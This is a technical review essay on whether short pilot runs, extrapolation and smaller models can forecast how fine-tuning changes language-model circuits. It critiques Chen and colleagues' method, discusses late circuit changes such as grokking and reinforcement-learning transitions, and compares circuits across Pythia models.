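In a toy case with two weights, $a$ sets the activation difference and $b$ sets the gradient, so the score is $E = ab$ and the sensitivity is $S = (b, a)$. The base model is at $(1, 0.1)$, where the score is 0.1. The pilot moves the weights by $(0, 0.02)$. With $K = 40$, the total move is $(0, 0.8)$ and the predicted endpoint is $(1, 0.9)$. The sensitivity is $(0.1, 1)$ at the start and $(0.9, 1)$ at the end. The dot product of either with the move is 0.8, so the average is also 0.8, and the forecast is $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$.

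The forecast equals $1 \times 0.9$, the score at the predicted endpoint, because $S$ is defined as the gradient of $E$, and integrating it along any path gives exactly the difference between the scores at the two ends. The trapezoidal formula therefore estimates the attribution score in a model with weights $\theta + K\Delta\theta$. Building that model and running attribution patching on it would be simpler and would avoid the trapezoidal rule's error. Chen and colleagues do not compare their formula with this alternative, so it is unclear whether the sensitivity calculation adds anything.

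Their implementation also uses a shortcut. The second part of $S$ contains a second derivative, which is expensive to compute in a large model, so they replace its product with the weight change by the difference between two ordinary gradients, one from the pilot model and one from the base model:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\cdot\Delta\theta \approx g(\theta') - g(\theta).$$

The circuits they computed with this shortcut were closer to the finished model's circuit than those computed with the second derivative itself. An approximation would not normally give a better forecast than the quantity it approximates. The forecast probably contains some larger error that the shortcut happens to offset.

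### Choosing K

The pilot run gives the direction in which to extrapolate, but not how far to go. To find suitable distances, Chen and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and compared each forecast's 50 highest-ranked components with those of a model that had completed full fine-tuning. They then averaged the forecasts from ten values of $K$ chosen at random from the range that worked.

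The range of $K$ that worked depended on how well the base model already did the task. On arithmetic and Boolean logic, where its accuracy started near zero, any value from about 10 to 80 worked. On IOI, a pronoun task and a task about Python docstrings, where its accuracy started much higher, the best values were between 0 and 10. Chen and colleagues explain that a model which already has most of the mechanism needs only small changes. This is plausible, and it would let a forecaster choose $K$ for a new task by first measuring the base model's accuracy. But their search included only three values in the lower range (0, 5 and 10), one of which is the static baseline.

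$K$ is hard to interpret as the length of the full run, and looks more like a setting that has to be tuned. The full run has 300 times as many training steps as the pilot and a learning rate 100 times as high. Assuming step size depends only on the learning rate, the full run would move the weights 30,000 times as far as the pilot if every step pointed the same way, and about 1,700 times as far if the steps pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. By this rough calculation, a model extrapolated with $K = 80$ is much closer to the pretrained model than to the finished one.

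The search for $K$ used the finished model, which isn't available to anyone who wants a forecast before the full run. This tuning also makes the published test somewhat too favourable, because the range of $K$ for a task came from the same kind of finished model that was later used to score the forecast.

Chen and colleagues recognise this practical difficulty and offer an automatic way to choose $K$. They attach a small two-layer network to the residual stream of the base model and train it to predict a good value. When the network read from the middle or last layer, the resulting forecasts shared 30% to 34% of their top 50 components with the finished model, about as many as with the averaging method (30% to 31%). Reading from the first layer gave only 24% to 28%. However, the network's training target was the overlap with finished models, so training it requires finished runs. A developer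 could reasonably train it on finished runs for older tasks and apply it to a new one, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing it on tasks absent from its training.

### The test on Mistral-7B

For the main test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B on four small tasks until it reached 100% accuracy, then used attribution patching to find the circuit in the finished model. They compared this circuit with three forecasts: the static baseline, the pilot model's circuit without extrapolation, and the extrapolated circuit. A component here is a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head. The table gives the percentage overlap among the top 50 components, followed by the KL divergence between the outputs of the predicted and finished circuits (lower is better).

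| Task | Static baseline | Pilot model | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 22 (1.37) | 18 (1.29) | 28 (1.03) |
| Pronoun gender | 18 (1.57) | 22 (2.23) | 36 (1.31) |
| IOI | 20 (1.72) | 22 (1.25) | 32 (0.93) |
| Docstring | 24 (1.31) | 22 (1.04) | 28 (1.01) |

The extrapolation was the best forecast on every task by both measures. On average it identified 15 or 16 of the 50 components, compared with 10 or 11 for each of the other two forecasts. Mistral-7B has more than 2,000 such matrices, so two unrelated lists of 50 would share about one matrix. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with single weights instead of whole matrices and found a similar gain. The overlaps were 30% to 34% for the extrapolation, 20% to 26% for the static baseline and 18% to 20% for the pilot model.

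The gain varies a lot between tasks. On the pronoun task, the extrapolation found nine more components than the static baseline did, a difference that would be hard to attribute to a favourable choice of $K$. On the docstring task, it found only two more, and its KL divergence was almost the same as the pilot model's. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these overlaps. All three forecasts missed most of the finished circuit, and the extrapolation's KL divergences of 0.93 to 1.31 are still large.

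The overlap figures may be a poor measure of how much of the mechanism the forecast captured. In one of the extrapolated rankings, the top ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the total causal effect of the top thousand. If the finished model's effects are similarly concentrated, about 40 of the 50 components in each list hardly matter. A forecast with an overlap of 32% could then include all the important components or none of them. The KL divergences make it less likely that the forecast missed them all, but a top-10 overlap would directly measure how many it included.

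The pilot model's poor result is little evidence about short pilots in general. After 60 prompts at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, the model had barely changed, so its circuit was bound to resemble the static baseline. Chen and colleagues did not test a pilot at the normal learning rate on, say, a tenth of the data, with the circuit taken directly from the resulting model. That would be the natural alternative to the extrapolation, and most developers would have the resources to run it.

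### When training changes direction

The formula relies on an accurate prediction of the endpoint. Suppose training in the toy case first increases $b$, as before, but later changes direction and ends at $(0.2, 0.5)$. The true score is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the extrapolated score of 0.9 is nine times the true score. The static baseline of 0.1 is correct, and the pilot model's score of 0.12 is close. If a second component has a constant score of 0.3, the extrapolation ranks the first component above it, but the second ranks higher in the finished model.

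This error came from assuming that the pilot's direction would last, not from the trapezoidal rule. With the true endpoint, the total move is $(-0.8, 0.4)$ and the average sensitivity is $(0.3, 0.6)$. Their dot product is $-0.24 + 0.24 = 0$, so the formula gives the correct score of 0.1. Averaging over ten values of $K$ wouldn't have helped, because all of them lie on the same line.

Chen and colleagues' derivation makes this assumption in an appendix. The main formula allows each training step to have its own direction, but the appendix replaces every step with the same $\Delta\theta$. Summing an infinite series of derivatives then gives $S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)$ as the sensitivity after $K$ steps. This result is correct, but it follows directly from the assumption, so it is not evidence that training moves in a straight line.

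Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. The lines fitted well, with typical $R^2$ values (the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for) near 0.8. The values were only around 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on example answers, the kind of training that Chen and colleagues forecast. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. In their account, the rewards are so uninformative about individual words that only the most frequent patterns survive averaging, and those keep pushing the weights in the same direction. They fitted the lines to complete runs, so a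 line based on the first few steps could only fit worse.

Extrapolation has worked best in reinforcement learning. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. They used the first 15% to 20% of the run to compute the single direction that best described the changes in each weight matrix. They then fitted a line to the movement along that direction and extended the line to build a predicted model. On the MATH benchmark, the predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, while the fully trained models scored 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5%.

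This doesn't carry over easily to the smaller pilot. For these results, Wei and colleagues used the first 75 to 100 steps of the actual run, at its normal learning rate (elsewhere they extrapolated from only 50). They describe the raw path of the weights as curved, but their direction summarizes many checkpoints, which removes much of the random variation between steps. When they extended a line through just two checkpoints, the scores fell slightly, to 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2%. In one test of a more flexible method, a polynomial fitted to the same movements produced a model that could solve almost none of the problems.

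They also measured only accuracy, and a predicted model could match the real one's accuracy with a different circuit. But their method produces a complete set of weights, so one could run attribution patching on a predicted model and the corresponding real checkpoint, then compare the two circuits. For supervised fine-tuning, the same comparison would show how much of the forecast error comes from training that changes direction. Some circuits change late in a run, which suggests that training does sometimes change direction.

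### Why smaller pilots predicted better

On IOI, Chen and colleagues ran pilots on 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the training data, using ten random seeds and 50 values of $K$ for each size. The average overlap with the finished model improved as the pilots got smaller, which seems counterintuitive. With only one or two training examples, however, the average fell and the predictions varied widely. With the data fixed at 1%, lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data also gave better predictions.

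They explain that a small weight change leaves a wider range of $K$ to explore, whereas a longer pilot picks up noise unrelated to the task. With one or two examples, the direction reflects those examples more than the task as a whole.

The explanation for the tiny samples is convincing, but the rest of the pattern could be a side effect of $K$. A pilot on 20% of the data moves the weights further than one on 1%, so with the same $K$ the extrapolation also goes further and may overshoot. Chen and colleagues say they drew $K$ from a valid range, but not whether they shortened that range for the larger pilots. A fair comparison would adjust $K$ so that every extrapolation covered the same distance. If the smallest pilot still gave the best result, its direction would be better.

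The result applies only to extrapolated forecasts. Without extrapolation, the pilot model's circuit should become a better forecast as the pilot gets longer, since a pilot that continued to the end would be the full run. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a longer pilot would be a waste of money for a developer with a larger budget.

### Tuning accuracy as evidence

Chen and colleagues developed the method to improve fine-tuning, and much of their evidence is the accuracy of the tuned models. They used the forecasts in two ways. In one, they trained only the 20% of individual weights with the highest forecast scores. In the other, they used LoRA and gave components higher in the forecast ranking a higher LoRA rank, meaning wider correction matrices and so more freedom to change. The table shows accuracy on two- to five-digit arithmetic for different rankings used to choose what to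 train.

| Ranking | Individual weights | Components |
|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 15.66 | 71.83 |
| Random | 43.77 | 76.41 |
| Static baseline | 55.83 | 83.52 |
| Pilot model | 87.16 | 99.60 |
| Extrapolation | 98.79 | 100.00 |

At the component level, the pilot model's ranking was almost as useful for tuning as the extrapolated one. But on the four tasks with overlap figures, the pilot model predicted the finished circuit no better than the static baseline did. The comparison is indirect because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a ranking can be useful for tuning even if it doesn't predict the finished circuit well.

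The tests of the predictor for $K$ also suggest that a large difference in forecast quality has little effect on accuracy. On Boolean logic, the forecast made from the first layer shared 24% of its top components with the finished model and led to an accuracy of 98.82%. The forecast made from the last layer shared 34% and led to an accuracy of 99.87%.

Harder problems separated the rankings more clearly. As Chen and colleagues increased the arithmetic to seven digits or six operations, accuracy fell sharply with the static baseline and the pilot model but held up well with the extrapolation. The extrapolation also gave the best results on five- and six-step arithmetic in two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B. These results are good evidence that it finds useful places to train when a task requires large changes, but weaker evidence about circuits, because Chen and colleagues do not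 report its overlap with a finished circuit for either larger model.

Arithmetic is an awkward test for other reasons. The questions are multiple-choice with seven options, some of which are nonsense strings, so a model can rule out several answers without calculating. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights scored only 15.66%, when random guessing would score about 14%. If the finished arithmetic model that Chen and colleagues used to calibrate $K$ was trained the same way, it had hardly learned the task, and its circuit was a poor standard for judging any forecast.

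Using the forecast to guide fine-tuning changes the run being forecast. The overlap figures compare the forecast with a run in which every weight was free to change, whereas the accuracy figures come from runs in which the forecast was used to set what could change and by how much. A component given more freedom to change may become important for that reason alone. Testing the forecast for such a run would require finding the circuit in the restricted model.

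Chen and colleagues also report that their results are stable. When they repeated the procedure with different pilot data, pilot seeds and values of $K$, the rank correlations between the resulting top-50 lists were at least 0.83, so a second pilot would give a similar forecast. They report a perfect correlation of 1.00 across different seeds for the final tuning, but this is guaranteed because the ranking is complete before that tuning begins. It therefore doesn't show whether different full runs produce the same circuit. The accuracies also hardly varied, but nearly every run scored close to 100%, which left little room for variation.

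### How good could the forecast be?

An overlap of 32% may be better than it looks, because a perfect score of 100% may be impossible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can end in many different states, depending on random choices. If two full runs with different seeds shared only 40% of their top components, no forecast made beforehand could reliably do much better than 40%.

Variation between circuit searches also limits how well a brief run can predict circuit changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* searched for circuits twice in the same model, using two random subsets of the same task data, and correlated the two rankings of all the edges. For the attention components on arithmetic, the correlation was only 0.45. The top-ranked edges may agree better, since most edges in such a ranking hardly matter, but two searches evidently don't return identical circuits even when the weights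 are the same.

Chen and colleagues report no comparison between two full runs, so the ceiling for their test is unknown. The gain on IOI closes 15% of the gap between the static baseline and a perfect list. But if two full runs would share 50% of their top components, the gain closes 40% of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling, and if they would share 35%, it closes 80%. A second full run on tasks this small would take little compute.

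## Circuit changes that come late in training

A short pilot run can reveal most of the final circuit if most of it forms early in fine-tuning, but the pilot will miss any changes that happen after it ends (late reorganisation). The few experiments that have followed circuits through fine-tuning include examples of both early formation and late reorganisation.

### Circuits that settle

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* gives the most direct evidence that circuits stabilize. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. The base model did poorly on most of these tasks. Its accuracy on number sequences, for example, was 15.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to between 67% and 93%, depending on the LoRA rank.

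At each of ten checkpoints, the researchers kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores and counted how many nodes (components) and edges had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint. To summarise the counts, they averaged them over the run and expressed the average as a percentage of the circuit's original size:

$$R = 100\% \cdot \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the change rate, $c_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that changed in the $i$-th of $n$ intervals, and $N_0$ is the number in the circuit before training. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 300, 200 and 100 of them change over three intervals, the rate is 20%. It would also be 20% if 200 edges changed in each interval, so seeing whether a circuit is settling requires the separate counts, which fell steadily during training. The change rate for edges was two to three times the rate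 for nodes, so a pilot run's list of components should stay accurate for longer than its list of connections. Full-parameter fine-tuning gave the same pattern.

But these runs were very short. The published settings imply that each had only about 100 to 500 weight updates, assuming a single GPU. The multiplication run had about 100, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 50. Many short pilots would be longer than these runs, which therefore provide little evidence about changes that need thousands of updates.

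Circuit change could also have slowed because the learning rate fell. Many fine-tuning recipes lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which makes updates smaller. The paper reports the initial warm-up but not the rest of the learning rate schedule, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the circuit itself.

The researchers repeated the addition and subtraction task with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The circuits settled in both, and OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest change rates. The researchers attribute the higher rates to size, but the three models come from different families, so other differences could explain them.

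### A turning point in learning new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, found that circuits form quickly and then change more slowly. They trained four models on biographies of invented people, including their birth dates, universities and employers, and searched for the circuits that recalled these facts throughout training. They measured how concentrated each circuit was by its entropy,

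$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e),$$

where $P(e)$ is edge $e$'s share of the total absolute attribution score. In a circuit of four equally important edges, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one edge has 85% of the total and the others 5% each, it is 0.59.

Entropy fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium, and epoch 1 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). In the two GPT-2 models, mover heads, which help extract the fact the model must output, were almost absent from the circuit at first. Their share grew until the turning point and then levelled off. Ou and colleagues conclude that training first develops fact extraction in the middle and later layers, then improves the information that the early layers supply to it.

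One of their experiments comes close to testing short pilots. They took GPT-2 Small's circuit from four points in training (the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end) and ran each circuit's edges in the model at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the circuits from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. A pilot that stopped before epoch 7 would therefore have predicted a clearly worse circuit, while one that stopped soon after could have done much better.

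Ou and colleagues also report that the circuits became steadily more similar to the final one, which is weaker evidence of settling. The final circuit's similarity to itself is always 1, so similarity would also rise if the circuit drifted at a constant speed until training stopped. They also found that the rise slowed at the same turning points as the fall in entropy, which is more informative.

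### A hundred epochs of indirect object identification

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs, or about 64,000 updates. After several different lengths of fine-tuning, they searched for the circuit by hand, using the path patching methods of the original IOI study. They also ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned model and measured the added components' contribution as the difference between the two circuits' scores.

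| Epochs | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, new circuit | Contribution of added components | Share of the new circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

The algorithm was the same at every fine-tuning duration. Existing heads performed their functions more strongly, and the added heads performed the same functions. For example, head 10 in layer 10, a backup name mover in the original model, had become a regular name mover by epoch 3. Even the heads that lower the correct name's score grew stronger. Chhabra and colleagues call this process amplification.

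A three-epoch pilot, 3% of the longest run, would have correctly predicted that the model would reuse the original heads. But it would have suggested that added components accounted for about a fifth of the circuit's performance, when their final share was 2%. The circuit kept growing, from 1.92% to 2.68% of the network, while the original heads became almost sufficient by themselves. The added heads may still have been active despite their low final share, because other heads may compensate when the added ones are disabled.

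In a separate measurement, the network's ability to compensate for the loss of one name mover grew linearly with training and then shifted abruptly. A pilot run that ended during the linear growth would have missed this shift, which Chhabra and colleagues do not explain.

They also trained the model on corrupted sentences, including a dataset in which each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier. After three epochs, the model still preferred "Mary" in a sentence about John and Mary, but the logit for "Mary" was 21.70 and the logit for "Elizabeth" was 21.40, which made "Mary" only about 1.35 times as probable. The name movers had already lost their ability to copy the recipient, and the S-inhibition heads were suppressing attention to both names. With more training, the preference for "Mary" disappeared. A circuit analysis of a pilot run stopped at epoch 3 would have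 found damage that scoring only the top answer would have missed.

In another corrupted dataset, the correct answer was the repeated name. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five epochs. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and disabling the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. Chhabra and colleagues describe this as localised corruption of existing heads, but the algorithm had also changed, since the model now output the repeated name instead of discarding it. Because many of the same heads carried out the new algorithm, a forecast scored by component overlap could have counted this run as reuse.

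Retraining both corrupted models on correct sentences for a few epochs restored the original mechanism, with circuits that were 95% and 96% faithful. The same happened on a second task, predicting that a war ends in a later year than it began. So the final circuit can depend on which data came last. If the full run uses its data in stages, a pilot that trains only on the first stage may predict a circuit that a later stage changes. Sampling a little data from every stage, in the same order, would reduce this risk.

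### Circuits that keep changing

The best evidence of late change in fine-tuning comes from Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi's *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026). They trained three instruction-tuned models on recent revisions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages and tested factual recall after every epoch. The models kept learning facts and then forgetting them, while their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict the training text, fell steadily.

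In a longer test, LLaMA 3.2 1B was trained for 100 epochs on 100 pages. Perplexity soon levelled off, but recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23% and stayed there. A pilot that ended at epoch 4 would have shown nearly the best recall of the whole run and no sign of the decline.

Mousavi and colleagues analyzed circuits in ten-epoch runs of the same model. The circuit's similarity to the base model's circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and continued to fall. They conclude that training repeatedly rewrites the circuits for factual recall, but slow drift in one direction could also explain the decline. They also ran the base model's circuit in later checkpoints, and it performed best in the last epochs, so training can't have completely overwritten the old pathways.

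Mousavi and colleagues used the same search method as Ou and colleagues to study how models learn facts, but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since one study compared each circuit with the first and the other compared each with the last. The studies also used different data, ordinary encyclopedia pages in one and template sentences about invented people in the other. Comparing circuits from consecutive checkpoints in both settings would show whether the circuits behaved differently.

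During pretraining, circuits often change after the model has learned the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that models first learned grammatical agreement and later concentrated it in fewer components. In several runs, the most important head also changed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the number of components needed to recover 80% of a model's performance on one task fell from 24 early in training to 13 at the end. A stable test score is therefore poor evidence of a stable circuit. However, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed five heads that complete repeated text in a small GPT-2 model, and all five kept that role through 8,000 further steps on a different collection of web text, which is a milder change of data than in most fine-tuning.

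### Grokking

The best-known late change, grokking, occurs in much smaller networks. A network first fits its training examples and only much later gets unseen examples right. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) credits the discovery to Power and colleagues, who reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks.

A standard example is modular addition, in which the network must give the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a prime $p$. With $p = 113$, the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. A network that trains on only some of the pairs can memorise them, or it can learn a rule that works for all pairs. One such rule uses waves. For a whole number $k$ between 1 and $p-1$, the expression

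$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and is smaller for every other candidate. A network that adds up several of these waves, each with its own frequency $k$, gets a clear peak at the right answer.

A network can fit its training data, learn the useful feature and reach high test accuracy at three different times. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a simplified model in which the useful feature can be close to its final strength while leftovers from fitting the training data keep test accuracy low. During that period, test accuracy would show none of the network's progress in learning the feature.

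Researchers have looked for progress measures, quantities that change before test accuracy does. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tested one on modular addition by keeping only the part of a network's output at eight frequencies, chosen from the training data. In all ten runs, the filtered output began to solve unseen pairs before the complete network did, by a median of roughly 700 updates. The filter worked by removing memorised terms that obscured the rule. In a deeper version of the network, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 99% and later fell.

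It is unclear how often anything similar happens in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that pretraining uses most texts about once, whereas grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples for many epochs also repeats a small dataset, but it starts from a network that already has general mechanisms. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) did find a delay in pretraining. On five grammatical phenomena, the model learned examples whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of training text before it learned examples whose key phrase had not.

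### Sudden changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also cause late changes, because it can only reinforce a method that the model has tried successfully. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a toy world where an agent had to switch to a new action after its old one failed. The algorithm samples attempts in groups and reinforces the better attempts in each group. The result depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new action. Training strengthened the old habit when this number was below a threshold, but above it the agent discovered the new action and applied it widely.

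A short pilot can be misleading even if it uses the same data and settings as the full run, because it may be too short to include a rare success. Suppose one group in 1,000 contains a success with a new method. A pilot with 500 groups has about a 61% chance of seeing none, while a full run with 50,000 groups would see about 50. From the pilot, a developer would probably predict that the model will reuse its existing circuits, but the model might learn the new method in the full run. A developer can estimate the success rate by sampling from the base model before training, although estimating a very low rate takes a large sample.

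Circuits could change late in training even if the weights move smoothly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the main direction of weight change in reinforcement learning evolves linearly, but also that training has two stages, in which basic skills improve first and reasoning emerges later.

### Truncated and compressed schedules

A developer with enough compute for a tenth of the full run can train either a truncated pilot or a compressed one. A truncated pilot follows the full run's learning-rate schedule and stops at 10%. A compressed pilot fits the complete schedule, including the final decay of the learning rate, into the same number of updates.

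Suppose the full run has $T$ updates and its learning rate falls linearly from $\eta$ to zero, so its learning rates sum to $\eta T/2$. The truncated pilot stops after $T/10$ updates, when the rate is still at 90% of its starting value, so its rates sum to $0.095\,\eta T$, or 19% of the full run's total. The compressed pilot also has $T/10$ updates, but its rate falls to zero, so its rates sum to $0.05\,\eta T$, or 10%. The truncated pilot can therefore move the weights almost twice as far in the same number of updates.

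A truncated pilot with the same seed and data order as the full run matches it up to the point where the pilot stops. But the pilot misses the later phase in which small updates let the weights settle. While the learning rate is high, each batch moves the weights a lot, and some components may be in the circuit only because of the most recent batches. Searching for the circuit at several neighbouring checkpoints and keeping the components that recur would remove some of this noise.

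The compressed pilot ends in a settled state, as the full run will, which makes their circuits easier to compare. However, the pilot's circuit stops changing because its learning rate falls to zero, so the plateau is not evidence that a longer run would have ended with the same circuit. The compressed pilot also spends less time at high learning rates, so it can miss changes that need many large updates. Neither pilot can detect a change that requires more passes over the data than that pilot makes.

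A compromise that takes little compute is to continue the truncated pilot from its last checkpoint for a few more updates while lowering the learning rate to zero. If the circuit stays the same, noise from the high learning rate was probably not distorting it.

The distinction between truncated and compressed pilots also affects how to read published results. Chhabra and colleagues don't say whether they compared checkpoints of one run or separate runs of different lengths. If they compared checkpoints, the three-epoch circuit is the one a truncated pilot would have produced. If they compared separate runs and the learning rate decayed in each, it is the one a compressed pilot would have produced.

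### When to trust a plateau

If a circuit is still changing quickly when the pilot run stops, its components at that point are a poor forecast of those in the full run. A short pilot can therefore be trusted to predict components only if the rate of change is falling. To predict the algorithm, we need the roles within the circuit to have settled, but individual heads and edges may still change.

The rate of circuit change should be measured relative to the size of the updates. If 100 edges change between two checkpoints at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and 10 change over the same number of updates at $10^{-6}$, the circuit may be no more stable than before. Two searches of the same weights disagree somewhat, so it also helps to repeat the search at one checkpoint with different examples to measure that disagreement. Once the change between checkpoints is no larger than the disagreement, the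 search can't detect any further settling.

Even a genuine plateau does not rule out later circuit changes, because a new mechanism can grow for a long time before it enters the list of top-scoring components. Suppose a component's attribution score starts at 0.01 and doubles every 100 updates, and the top 50 components all score at least 0.3. The component will enter the top 50 after about 490 updates. If the pilot stops after 400, the top 50 will be unchanged, although the component's score will have grown to 0.16. Recording every component's score, not just the top 50, would reveal this growth.

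### Measures that could give warning

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a capability can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually, and in such cases internal measurements could give advance warning. A pilot can track circuit entropy as well as the scores of components outside the circuit. If entropy is still falling steeply, the circuit is probably still forming. However, the turning points that Ou and colleagues found are easier to recognise after a run than during it, and a flat entropy curve can't rule out a second transition.

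A forecaster who can name the algorithm that might take over can get a more specific warning. In the IOI case, that algorithm could be copying the second name, so the forecaster would use the pilot to track the logit difference on sentences that mention the recipient first. The size of the difference is more useful than accuracy because it can shrink for a long time before the answer changes, as it did with the randomly named recipients. The filtered output in modular addition works on the same principle, but it requires knowing what form the new algorithm will take.

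Changes in behaviour can also precede a change in the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that the number of turns an agent took per task rose sharply about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb, it suggests saving a checkpoint when the number exceeds 1.5 times its normal level. This is enough warning to rescue a run in progress, but it would help a pilot run only if that run stopped within those 15 steps.

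Attention patterns are a less reliable signal. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found heads in Pythia-1B that attended strongly to the preceding token early in pretraining, but disabling them did not harm the model's predictions. In an early checkpoint of OLMo, a group of heads already affected the model's predictions before their characteristic attention pattern had formed. Researchers who use a pilot run to look for a new kind of head should therefore also disable the candidate heads at each checkpoint and measure how much the output changes.

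## Carrying a circuit from a smaller model to a larger one

A pilot run on a smaller model can be long enough to show changes that appear late in fine-tuning, but at most the circuit's roles and the connections between them can carry over to the larger model.

### Matching roles step by step

To make such a forecast, a researcher finds the circuit in the small model, identifies each component's role, and writes a test for each role that doesn't depend on the component's position. The researcher then uses these tests to look for the same roles and connections in the large model.

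Tigges and colleagues applied tests of this kind to IOI in the Pythia models. The name mover test checks whether a head copies the name it attends to. They took the model's representation of a name after the first layer, multiplied it by the weights that determine the head's output, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit is among the five highest. To find duplicate token heads, they gave the model repeated sequences and measured each head's attention from a token to its earlier copy. A similar test finds induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to "B".

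A high score shows only that a head can perform a role, so researchers must also check that the model uses the head for the task. Tigges and colleagues did this with path patching, working backwards from the output. They patched the path from each head to the logits and tested whether the heads with large effects were copying. Next, they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers to find candidate S-inhibition heads. A candidate qualified if removing its positional signal lowered the logit difference, reduced the name movers' attention to the recipient and increased their attention to the subject. Finally, they patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads to look for duplicate token heads and induction heads.

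The score for each step is the share of the total effect that comes from heads with the expected role:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} |e(h \to R)|}{\sum_{h \in U} |e(h \to R)|}.$$

Here $R$ is the group of receiving heads, $U$ contains all the heads that could influence them, and $C$ contains those that passed the role test. The term $e(h \to R)$ is the change in the logit difference when the researcher patches the path from head $h$ to $R$. Suppose three S-inhibition heads have effects of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the name movers, and the effects of the other heads in $U$ add up to 1.2. The share is 1.8/3.0, or 60%. The other 40% comes from heads that the researcher would not have expected from the small model's circuit.

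To forecast how fine-tuning will change a circuit, the researcher would analyse the small model before and after its pilot run. It also makes sense to test the large pretrained model for the same roles, which requires no training. If the two models start with different circuits, the pilot is less likely to show what fine-tuning will do to the larger one.

### The same roles across the Pythia models

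The Pythia family suits this comparison because its models share an architecture and a training dataset. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: 11 from the first 512 training steps, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the full run covers about 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks at each checkpoint, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, they measured only behaviour because the circuit search would have taken too much computation.

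| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Correlation between model size and circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 0.90 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 0.72 |

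All the models except the smallest ended with about the same performance on each task. They also learned the tasks after similar amounts of text, because the necessary heads emerged at similar times. In most models, induction heads and successor heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and support the greater-than task. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, as the model began to solve IOI or just before.

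The heads did not emerge much earlier in larger models. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model. If fine-tuning works the same way, a small-model pilot should train on as much data as the full run, because a smaller model wouldn't need proportionally less data to develop heads with the same roles.

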